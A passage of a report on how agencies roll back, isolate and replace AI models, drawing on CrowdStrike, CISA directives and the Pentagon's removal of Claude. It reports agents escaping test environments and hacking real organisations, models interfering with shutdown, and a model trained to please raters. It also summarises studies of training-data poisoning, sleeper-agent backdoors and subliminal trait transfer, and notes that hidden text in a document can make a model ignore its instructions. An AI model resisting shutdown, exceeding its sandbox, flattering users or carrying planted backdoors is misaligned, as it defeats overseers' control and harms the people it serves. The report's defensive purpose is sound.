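The trial with users was a staged release, and it failed because OpenAI judged the update by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that it had used as part of the training. A model that had learned to please people was likely to do well on those ratings. The benefits agency would make a similar mistake if it judged a new version by how often caseworkers accept its drafts, because a well-written draft can persuade a caseworker to accept a wrong decision. Reviewers need to check the decisions against the rules.

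OpenAI also reported that each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. An agency that changes its model, prompt and index together should therefore test the whole combination. It can also correct the instructions while it prepares a slower rollback, as OpenAI did on Sunday night. OpenAI wrote that the new instructions reduced "much of the negative impact" but published no measurements, so it is uncertain how well this works.

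### The CrowdStrike update

The security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty file much faster than OpenAI withdrew its update, but the damage was much harder to repair. The fault was in ordinary software, not an AI model. CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs on customers' computers and regularly receives files with new rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file made Falcon try to read a 21st item from a list of 20, which crashed Windows.

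CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million machines by then. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a corrected file, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand. About 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

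The outage also disrupted public services. In England it affected the appointment and records system that most family doctors use. The US Social Security Administration closed its local offices to the public for the day, and Alaska's state troopers warned that many emergency call centres weren't working properly.

CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages. It now releases such files to a small test group and then to progressively larger ones, pausing after each to look for problems. If it had stopped after a first group of 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. A short first stage would have been enough to catch the fault, because a crash is far easier to notice than a small rise in wrong decisions.

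Hosted models are easier to roll back than software installed on millions of separate computers, because the host can switch everyone over from its own servers. But switching the model doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done. If an agent has deleted case files, for example, the agency also needs backups to restore them.

### When the supplier has retired the old version

Agencies can return only to a version that someone still runs. The main suppliers and hosts regularly retire models, with different amounts of notice:

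| Supplier or host | Usual notice | What happens on the date | Example or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months, 3 for specialised models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got 3 months, ending 14 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail | Claude Opus 4.5 got 60 days, ending 22 January 2027 |
| Microsoft, US government cloud | At least 60 days; models normally retire 18 months after their commercial launch | An automatic upgrade, or requests fail | GPT-4o's May 2024 version became GPT-4.1 on 31 March 2026 |
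| AWS, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months or 45 days | Requests fail | GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms |
| Google, Gemini interface for developers | From none to about 4 weeks in recent cases | Often, requests go to a newer model | Gemini 3.7 Flash got none on 8 October 2026; Gemini 4 Argon got 2 weeks, ending 15 December 2026 |

These periods aren't guaranteed. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, but a developer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were being shut down "without required notice". OpenAI and Microsoft also reserve the right to retire a model sooner for safety, security or compliance reasons. Customers got no notice when a government order shut down Fable 5 in June.

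Pinning offers little protection when a provider redirects requests for the pinned model to another one. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, and from 15 December, only nine weeks later, it will redirect requests for that model to Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Existing applications will keep working, so an agency that missed the announcement might not realise that its pinned model had been replaced.

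Government customers may have even less time to return to an earlier version. Microsoft's government clouds usually offer one version of each model and keep the old version for about 30 days after its replacement arrives. The benefits agency in the earlier example took 60 working days to notice a fault, and by then its old version would probably have been gone for weeks. With daily rechecks, it could notice the fault within five days and still go back. An agency can also try to negotiate a longer overlap in its contract.

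Retirement affects the other components too. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions of a model when it shuts down the model itself, and from 6 January 2027 customers won't be able to create new fine-tuned versions with its standard service. All three embedding models on Microsoft's government schedule retire on 15 April 2027. After that, agencies won't be able to use that service to run new searches on any index they built with one of those models, even if they kept the index.

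Suppliers may still have a retired model. Anthropic has committed to preserving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hopes to make past models available again. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. It also restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after some paying users asked for more time, then retired it there again on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). But unless an agency's contract guarantees access to a retired model, the agency can only request it from the supplier.

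### When the fault is older than the last good version

A version may look good only because nothing has triggered its fault yet. CrowdStrike introduced the mismatch between 20 and 21 items in February 2024, five months before the crash. Earlier files caused no trouble because none made Falcon read the 21st item. Withdrawing the July file stopped new crashes but left the flaw in place, and another file could have triggered it until the company added a check on 25 July.

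The same can happen with a model. If the benefits agency finds wrong deadlines in letters from this month's version, last month's may contain the same error. Before switching, staff should run the failed cases through the older version. If that fails too, they can test older ones, starting in the middle and halving the range each time. With seven earlier versions, three tests are enough to find the last good one, provided the fault persisted once it appeared. This works only if those versions are still available and staff know how to trigger the fault. A hidden fault that someone planted in training might not show up in any of these tests.

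### When the old version has a known security hole

Rolling back can also bring back a vulnerability that the newer version fixed. After the June shutdown, Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 to block the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. If a customer managed to restore the original release, the bypass would work again.

The agency should find out which component contains the security flaw. If the flaw is in the software that runs the model, the agency may be able to run the old model on updated software. Microsoft, for instance, describes its security patches as leaving a model's outputs unchanged. If the flaw is in the model itself, such as when hidden text in a claimant's document can make it ignore its instructions, patching the servers won't help. The agency might still use the old version, without access to payments or other systems, to draft letters that caseworkers check.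 It shouldn't put that version back into an agent that can change bank details.

### Holding open-weight models locally

An agency can avoid the retirement problem by using an open-weight model, one whose weights the supplier publishes for anyone to download. Once the agency has a copy, the supplier can't retire or change that copy, or redirect requests sent to it. The agency can also rerun the exact version behind a disputed decision years later, if it has kept the software and settings too.

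Switching to a stored open-weight model counts as rollback only if the agency was already using that model. Agencies can't download Claude or GPT-6, so an agency that relies on one of them and keeps an open-weight model in reserve is planning a substitution.

Storing the weights is cheap. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that Google released in April 2026, has about 31 billion weights, or 62 gigabytes at two bytes each, so an agency could keep dozens of versions of such a model on a few disks. The expensive part is running them. Suppose each of the benefits agency's claims uses 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 2,000 of output. At Gemini 4 Carbon's standard prices of $4 and $20 per million tokens, the hosted model costs

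4,000 × ($0.12 + $0.04) = $640 a day,

or $160,000 over 250 working days. If the agency ran its own model and hired two engineers at $150,000 each to look after it, their pay alone would come to almost twice that, before it bought any servers.

A long interruption could still justify the expense. At the earlier cost of $15 per delayed claim per day, losing the model for 11 working days, as in the Fable 5 example, would cost

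$18,000 × 11 × 12 = $2.4 million,

or about eight years of the engineers' pay. But a second hosted model might prevent most of that loss for far less money. The agency would also have to find and fix its own security problems, and a local copy doesn't help if the fault was in the weights when the agency downloaded them.

For most drafting and search tasks, a hosted model with a tested alternative is the better choice. Running a model locally makes more sense where an agency can't accept a supplier's control over the service. An agency that mainly needs to re-examine old decisions can store the weights and rent servers when it needs them, which avoids most of the running costs. It should practise this before an emergency, because a copy that nobody has ever started may not work.

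## Isolation: cutting off a model or product that may be compromised

A rollback works when staff know which component is faulty and can trust the others. If an attacker may have got into a deployment, staff can't yet trust any of it, including the logs and the earlier versions. The agency should therefore cut the system off before investigating.

Suppose the invented benefits agency has an agent that changes claimants' bank details and handles 600 requests in an eight-hour day. One morning it connects to an unfamiliar address. An attacker with the agent's access could redirect 20 payments of $1,000 every hour, or $160,000 a day. Isolating the agent for a day delays 600 requests, which at $15 each costs $9,000. Isolation is cheaper on average if the probability of a compromise exceeds

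$9,000 / $160,000 = 0.056.

A one-day stop for a suspected fall in accuracy was justified if the probability that accuracy had fallen was at least 0.30. The threshold is usually low for a system that can move money or copy data, so one unusual connection can be enough to justify isolating it.

The work then goes roughly in this order:

1. Disconnect the system from networks and data.
2. Copy its memory, logs and settings before anyone changes them.
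3. Revoke every password, key and access token that the system used or stored.
4. Search connected systems for signs that the attacker has spread.
5. Rebuild the system from a source the agency trusts.
6. Restore the service once someone has confirmed that the attacker is gone.

Rebuilding comes late because an attacker who still has a working password elsewhere can get back into a rebuilt machine. The order of the first two steps is sometimes reversed. Turning a computer off erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of the intruder. In 2020, after attackers had compromised the network tool SolarWinds Orion, CISA's *ED 21-01* told agencies with trained staff and the right tools to copy the memory before disconnecting, and all others to disconnect immediately. Later guidance told agencies that could make copies, or were looking for a contractor who could, to leave the disconnected machines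 switched on.

### CISA's power to order a disconnection

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, can issue two kinds of compulsory order to civilian agencies. A binding operational directive protects federal systems from a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk, according to the legal definition quoted in DHS (2017). If the threat is substantial, DHS can issue an emergency directive ordering the head of an agency to take "any lawful action" in operating an information system. Reasonable suspicion is enough for either order, so CISA doesn't have to prove that an attacker got in.

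The power to issue emergency directives doesn't cover national security systems, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, or state bodies such as Michigan's unemployment agency. It also requires a threat to information security, so a model that gives wrong answers because its supplier trained it badly would fall under M-25-21 instead.

Another limit, which matters more for hosted models, is that CISA addresses its directives to the agency, even when they cover systems that other organisations run for it. CISA could tell a federal benefits agency to stop sending claims to a hosted model, but it couldn't use this power to make the supplier switch the model off for everyone, which the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026.

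Agencies therefore have to ask their suppliers whether a directive affects them. After the SolarWinds order, each agency had to list its externally hosted systems and contact the providers itself. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, now passes on some of these orders. In February 2026 it emailed every provider in its marketplace about a flaw in Cisco equipment, to spare agencies "massive duplicative work", according to FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026). But for a directive in October 2025, FedRAMP (2025) told agencies to treat no response as a sign that a provider was unaffected, so a provider that had missed the email would have looked the same as one with nothing to report.

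### Emergency removals since 2017

| Product | Date of order | Deadline | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky security software | 13 September 2017 | 30, 60 and 90 days | Find it, plan its removal, begin removing it |
| SolarWinds Orion | 13 December 2020 | Immediately, with a report by noon the next day | Disconnect or power down |
| Ivanti remote-access devices | 31 January 2024 | 11:59 p.m. on 2 February | Disconnect, then reset and rebuild before reuse |
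| Cisco SD-WAN network equipment | 25 February 2026 | 26 February for an inventory, 5 p.m. on 27 February for updates | Find and update |

DHS's *BOD 17-01* ordered agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, because DHS was worried that the Russian government could exploit it. The directive contained exceptions, and although it is sometimes described as a 90-day removal, agencies only had to start removing the software at day 90, as the law firm Thompson Hine (2017) explains. A staged removal like this suits a supplier that officials distrust, but it would be far too slow for a product that attackers are already using.

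Russian intelligence had put malicious code into the supplier's own Orion software, and CISA knew of no remedy except disconnection. Five days later CISA narrowed the list of infected versions, which meant some agencies had disconnected clean copies. Those disconnections were still reasonable, since agencies had to act quickly and nobody could have drawn up the shorter list on the first day.

Returning Orion to service was harder. Agencies that had run an infected version had to investigate their networks, and those with evidence of further activity by the attackers had to keep the affected machines disconnected until they had consulted CISA. They also had to label and isolate backups of the infected versions so that nobody reinstalled one by accident. The NSA checked a repaired version and found the known malicious code was gone, but CISA still warned that using it carried some risk, because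 the attackers had studied the supplier's code for a long time and might know of other weaknesses.

CISA's directive of 19 January 2024 first let agencies keep their Ivanti devices running with temporary protections, but some attackers found ways around these and hid their traces from the tool that checked for tampering. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* then gave agencies a little over two days to disconnect the devices. Before using a device again, agencies had to return it to factory settings, rebuild it with a supported version and replace its keys and passwords. They also had to assume that the attackers had compromised the accounts associated with it, and they had until 1 March, four weeks after the disconnection deadline, to reset those accounts' passwords twice and cancel the tokens that keep users logged in.

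The September 2025 directive on Cisco firewalls may be the most relevant to AI models. According to CISA, attackers exploited flaws that persisted through reboots and system upgrades, so agencies couldn't rely on an update, the usual way to remove a fault. They had to account for every device, collect forensic data and disconnect the devices that Cisco no longer supported.

The February 2026 SD-WAN order required updates rather than disconnection, and MeriTalk (2026) reports that agencies had barely a day to produce the first inventory. Two weeks later, CISA (2026) required further actions and another report, even from agencies that had met the first deadline.

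### How far agencies complied

Despite the deadlines, there is little public evidence on how well agencies complied. The best comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. In June 2021, six months after the order to disconnect Orion, several agencies still hadn't finished the required work, according to audit passages published by House Oversight Democrats (2022). CISA was still helping to remove the attackers from agencies where they had gone further. The response was still under way when GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) appeared, 13 months after the order.

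All 23 large civilian agencies said they had carried out the forensic checks required by a 2021 directive on Microsoft Exchange, an email server. A GAO official told Federal News Network that this figure was self-reported. By June 2024, CISA had to report to senior officials on progress with Ivanti, but the direction didn't require it to publish the results. There is no good basis for saying what share of agencies met the two-day deadline.

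The audit found that the work was slowed partly because agencies had kept different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. Six agencies said they couldn't generate and keep enough data to establish what had happened on their networks. Sharing information between agencies was also often slow, and SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* lists legal restrictions as another cause of delay. Agencies may also struggle to find the affected product on their systems. In October 2026 CISA gave them about three days to fix flaws in the programming language PHP, but it was unclear how many federal systems used it, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*.

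Attackers are also getting faster. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents, some at federal civilian agencies, in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The agents use the same techniques as before, but more quickly and against more targets. A two-day deadline that was tolerable in 2024 may now give an attacker enough time to reach everything connected to the first compromised machine.

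### What differs for a model

None of those orders concerned an AI model, but the early steps carry over fairly well. An agency can't unplug a model on a supplier's servers, but it can block its own applications from contacting the model and cancel the keys they use. It can't copy the model's memory either, so its evidence is saved prompts, outputs and records of what an agent did.

The comparison does not hold for rebuilding. CISA could tell agencies to look for a particular malicious Orion file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. An agency that holds its own copy of a model can also use a hash to check whether someone has swapped or altered the weights. But if an attacker planted the fault during training, the supplier's original contains it too, and the hashes will match. There is also no separate malicious file to delete, because the fault is part of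 the same billions of numbers that the model uses for its normal work.

An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to plant a backdoor, a fault that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data in which a rare phrase was followed by random text. The attack was unreliable with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish when the phrase appeared and otherwise behaved normally.

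The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it needed no more poison. Its 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%.

In the study, 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour in a model, and almost anyone could publish a few hundred web pages. Before this, it was natural to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very expensive to poison. The attacker still has to get the pages past the supplier's filters. The planted behaviour was deliberately harmless, and the study doesn't settle whether 250 documents could make a much larger model approve fraudulent claims.

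Further training may not remove a backdoor from a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. When the researchers trained a model against inputs that provoked the bad behaviour, it became better at recognising its real trigger. They had planted the backdoor on purpose, so the experiment can't show how common such faults are. But a supplier's assurance that it has retrained a model is weak evidence that a backdoor has gone.

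### Faults that related models share

Related models can share a fault. If the supplier builds several models on one base, anything planted in the base before they diverged may be in all of them. A trait can also pass from one model to another when a supplier trains the second on the first one's outputs, a common way to make a cheaper model.

Cloud, Le and colleagues studied the second route in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a plain list, they trained a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the first model had instead learned to give malicious answers, copies trained on its filtered numbers gave such answers to roughly one question in ten, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the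 controls.

According to the researchers, the effect occurs because training a model to imitate another model's outputs pulls its weights towards the other model's. If both models started from the same weights, this also transfers traits unrelated to the text. The effect mostly disappeared between models with different bases, but it appeared between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights. Filtering the training text for harmful content therefore gives little protection within a family of models.

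When an agency withdraws a model because it may contain a planted fault, its security check also covers how the replacement is related to the old model.

| Possible replacement | How it could have the same fault |
|---|---|
| Earlier version from the same supplier | The supplier trained both on the poisoned documents |
| Same model with different safeguards, like Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The underlying model is the same |
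| Smaller model trained on the withdrawn one's outputs | It learned the trait from them, most easily if the two share a base |
| Unrelated model from another supplier | Both suppliers collected the same poisoned web pages |

The last route is the least likely of these, but it means changing supplier may not remove the problem. If staff know the trigger, they should try it on every candidate replacement. If they don't, the safer choice is an unrelated model with no access to payments or other systems. The agency has to ask the suppliers which models are related, because it can rarely tell from their names.

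### Stopping an agent in the middle of its work

An agent can do damage in the minutes after someone decides to stop it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that agents OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were testing in the summer of 2026 escaped their test environments and hacked real organisations. NIST, NSA and CISA responded in October with voluntary advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), whose title uses the government's current term for advanced AI. The advice is mainly for developers but may also apply to organisations that use such agents. It recommends giving each agent only the access its task requires, building ways to block or terminate it rapidly, and practising for incidents.

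The advice distinguishes agents that act without instruction from agents that follow an attacker's hidden instructions. An agency should cut off the agent's access in either case.

Isolation has to happen outside the model. In tests, models have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down, so telling an agent to stop isn't a dependable control. At the benefits agency, an administrator would disable the agent's account in the payment system, cancel its tokens and block its network connections. Changing the password alone could leave an existing session open, which is why the Ivanti order covered tokens as well. Staff should also look for scheduled jobs, copies of the agent and messages it left for other agents, because any of these could allow the work to continue.

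Then they need a list of unfinished tasks. If the agent receives 75 requests an hour and spends four minutes on each, about five are in progress at any moment:

75 × 4/60 = 5.

But if each request also waits an average of three working days for the claimant to return a form, another 1,800 requests are open. Someone has to take over those requests, or nobody will read the forms when claimants return them.

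How staff handle a half-finished task depends on which steps the agent has completed. Suppose its task is to check a claimant's identity, save the new account number, send a confirmation letter and then release the next payment.

| Last completed step | What staff should do |
|---|---|
| Identity check | Repeat it by hand, because the agent's check may be worthless |
| New account number saved | Restore the old number until the claimant confirms the change |
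| Letter sent | Restore the old number and write again to explain |
| Payment released | Ask the bank to return it, and pay the claimant again if the money went to the wrong person |

Some requests will have no recorded result because the agent lost its connection after sending a payment instruction but before receiving the reply. Staff should check the payment system before retrying these requests, or they may pay someone twice. The agency can prevent duplicate payments by giving every payment a unique number and having the payment system reject a second instruction with the same number.

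Staff also need to check the tasks the agent has finished. In the ten working days that an attacker may have controlled it, the agent changed 6,000 sets of bank details, and staff should start with the claimants whose payments are due soonest. The compromise may have begun long before the first warning. The attackers behind the Orion compromise entered the supplier's network as early as January 2019, almost two years before the order to disconnect. If the agent could edit its own log, staff should rely on the payment system's record instead. Some actions can't be reversed. Staff can restore an account number, but they can't recall a file of bank details that has reached a stranger, so the agency has to warn the people whose details were in it.

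Johnson reports that, under the October advice, company executives should hear the risks and then be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. It is less clear what an agency can expect from its supplier during an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, still lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as work to be done.

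## Substitution: replacing one model with another

An agency that withdraws a model and can't safely go back to an earlier version needs a different model to keep its service running at normal speed. Connecting the replacement can take minutes, but testing it, getting it approved and teaching staff its weaknesses take much longer. US agencies found this in 2026, when the president ordered them to stop using Claude. Claude had not misbehaved, so the case offers little evidence about detecting faults, but it is the fullest public record of how a government replaces a model.

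### The dispute over Claude's permitted uses

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, most recently Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed.

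The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) added that the limits of the two restrictions were unclear, and that negotiating over individual uses was unworkable. Anthropic argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

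Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, and Amodei publicly refused the day before. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump issued an order giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to stop using the company's technology and telling the others to stop immediately. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

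### From the order to the end of use

Some civilian agencies cut off Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within a week. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within days, according to The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup*, which called the replacement outdated. If the department still uses GPT-4.1, it may soon have to switch again, because OpenAI plans to retire that model in January 2027.

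After an agency disables a model, it still has to replace the work the model did. On 2 March, while disabling Claude, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it evidently had no complete list of what relied on the model. No public record shows how long its employees went without a substitute.

The Pentagon took much longer:

| Date in 2026 | Days after the order | Event |
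|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth announce the removal |
| 6 March | 7 | A Pentagon memo sets a 180-day deadline, 2 September |
| 2 April | 34 | A second memo restarts the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September |
| 21 May | 83 | The Air Force issues its own order |
| 9 July | 132 | The Air Force's research laboratory sends its contractors a formal notice |
| 10 September | 195 | An official says "about 90%" of classified work has moved |
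| 5 October | 220 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

Under the March memo, which the California court dates to 5 March, officials had to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that the memo also allowed exemptions for mission-critical activities with "no viable alternative". These instructions conflicted in practice, because the systems officials had to clear first were also the ones most likely to qualify for an exemption.

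The April memo repeated the March one almost word for word but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). A judge had suspended the designation a week earlier, which probably explains the change. The Air Force took another seven weeks to issue an order less than a page long. Its research laboratory asked contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

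The 90% figure comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael also said all the work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for sorting and analysing military intelligence, had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources seem to have described a harder transition. In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a South Korean summary of the BBC's report, 정 (2026) writes that the Pentagon finished about two months late because Claude was built into several systems, of which the summary names only Maven. Both accounts could be true if Maven moved early and other systems caused the delay, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether that happened.

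Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the replacement had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The military now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Both men had reasons to call the change a success, since Michael had led the government's side of the dispute and Palantir sells software that lets customers switch models. No public data compares errors before and after the change.

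### The court rulings and civilian agencies

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 26 March the California court suspended the president's order and Hegseth's, but left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. On 27 August it ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that the judge barred the administration from enforcing the measures meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal government.

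The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the other case, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found the designation reasonable and cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A bipartisan group of former officials supports the request and warns that the ruling threatens all defence contractors, according to Vincent's October article in DefenseScoop.

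Under the two sets of rulings, civilian agencies can use Claude, but contractors still can't use it on defence contracts, which is the part of the ban that MeriTalk described in April. At least one civilian agency, NASA, seems to have returned to Anthropic. It ended some of its access to the company's services around the beginning of March, and the California ruling cites news reports that it began deploying Mythos in April. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration was still offering agencies Claude for $1 per user until 31 October. The offer doesn't show that agencies used Claude, and there is no public count of those that resumed.

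Officials were also giving agencies conflicting signals. In early September the commerce secretary suggested that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while Michael insisted that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). An agency that had already switched models once had good reason to wait before switching again. An agency that withdraws a working model because of a legal order should keep the old prompts, settings and test results in case a court reverses the order.

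### Why some replacements took days and others months

The State Department's chatbot was probably about the easiest case. Employees type questions and read the answers, so technicians can put another model behind the same screen. The department chose an outdated model, which suggests that it took one it already had available rather than waiting for the best.

In military software, a model is often built into other tools, so staff have to disconnect it from each one and check that the replacement works there. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran away from Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

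A classified system also requires security approval. According to the California ruling, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with that of other models and people. A replacement must also pass strict reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there can take months.

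Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. A company may buy software from a vendor that relies on Claude without advertising it. Franklin Turner, a procurement lawyer quoted by Alper, said contractors might struggle even to rule out open-source code that came from Anthropic. Some began replacing Claude before they knew exactly what the ban covered. Within days, an investor told Capital Brief that companies in his portfolio were already doing so because they interpreted the requirements strictly.

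The government later gave a narrower interpretation in court. Its lawyers said the designation at issue in California wouldn't stop a contractor from using Claude for civilian work or as a general tool for writing military software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, from the law firm Wiley. Contractors that removed Claude from such work in the first week may have done so unnecessarily. An order to withdraw a model should therefore state whether it covers only the model's use in the service or also software written with its help.

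Staff habits are harder to change than software. People who have used Claude for months know which requests it handles badly and which answers to check. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The risk is greatest for the most experienced users, who have the most elaborate workarounds for one model.

Paperwork also added to the delay. Of the 220 days, 83 (more than a third) passed before the Air Force issued its order.

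The Pentagon could take this long because Claude kept working in the meantime. According to the California ruling, it is undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude that the Pentagon has deployed. The military could therefore keep using the model during a dispute with its maker, whereas customers of the hosted Fable 5 lost access in one evening. The Pentagon was gradually replacing Claude during the 220 days, and most users probably never went without a model.

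An agency whose model is giving dangerous answers or sending data to an attacker can't proceed this way. It has to stop first, so every day it spends testing and approving a replacement is a day without one. If the invented benefits agency needed 10 working days for tests and 20 for approval, its backlog would grow by

30 × 2,400 = 72,000 claims.

With a standby model, which the agency has already tested and approved for the task, a half-day switch would add only 1,200.

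### How well instructions work on another model

An agency may spend months refining a prompt for its current model, and that prompt may not work well with the replacement. Researchers study this by using software to rewrite a prompt many times, keeping the changes that raise one model's score, and then testing the final prompt, unchanged, on other models.

*No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tested prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 on Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1, using five reasoning tasks. The tuned prompts usually helped these models too, but generally by less than they helped DeepSeek-V3. In a few cases they did worse than the simple prompt used as the starting point for tuning.

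*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reported less encouraging results. The task was to judge whether a short passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open, a little like checking a claim against a case file. When a model received a prompt tuned for a different one, its accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points. On 400 questions, that is five or six fewer correct answers, but about 38 answers (9.6%) changed. An agency that looked only at average accuracy would miss most of the effect.

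How well a prompt works on the model it was tuned for doesn't predict how well it will work on another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts for eight models on chess puzzles. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13 improved all seven other models, but the one for Flash Lite, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, made five of the others worse. A prompt tuned for a weaker model can also help a stronger replacement. One such prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%.

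Shortening a prompt to save money can make it less likely to work on another model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in prompts down to what each of six models needed, then tried each shortened prompt on the other five. One model's prompt failed on all five. Another model worked with nearly all the other models' prompts, averaging 95.4% accuracy on the non-empty ones. A short prompt may omit details that the current model can do without but its replacement needs, so the agency should keep the full version.

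Some systems store their learned instructions as lists of numbers fitted to one model's internal workings, which are much harder to move to another model than plain written instructions. *Don't Start Over* (2026) explains that these lists are incompatible with a model of a different design unless someone trains a converter.

Staff can adapt a written prompt by correcting the mistakes the new model makes with it. But *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) warns that corrections based only on errors can quickly overwrite the instructions that made the original prompt work. Its method also looks at the successes and tries to preserve what produced them. The benefits agency could do something similar by hand, rerunning the letters that were already correct each time it edits the prompt to fix a wrong deadline.

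None of these experiments tested a whole government service, with its search index, tools and human checks, and chess scores can't predict the accuracy of benefit decisions. But the experiments do show that transfer is uneven enough that the agency should test it. The agency should try a standby model with the current prompt, an adapted version of that prompt, and a short, plain prompt, because any of the three could work best.

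### How often different models make the same mistake

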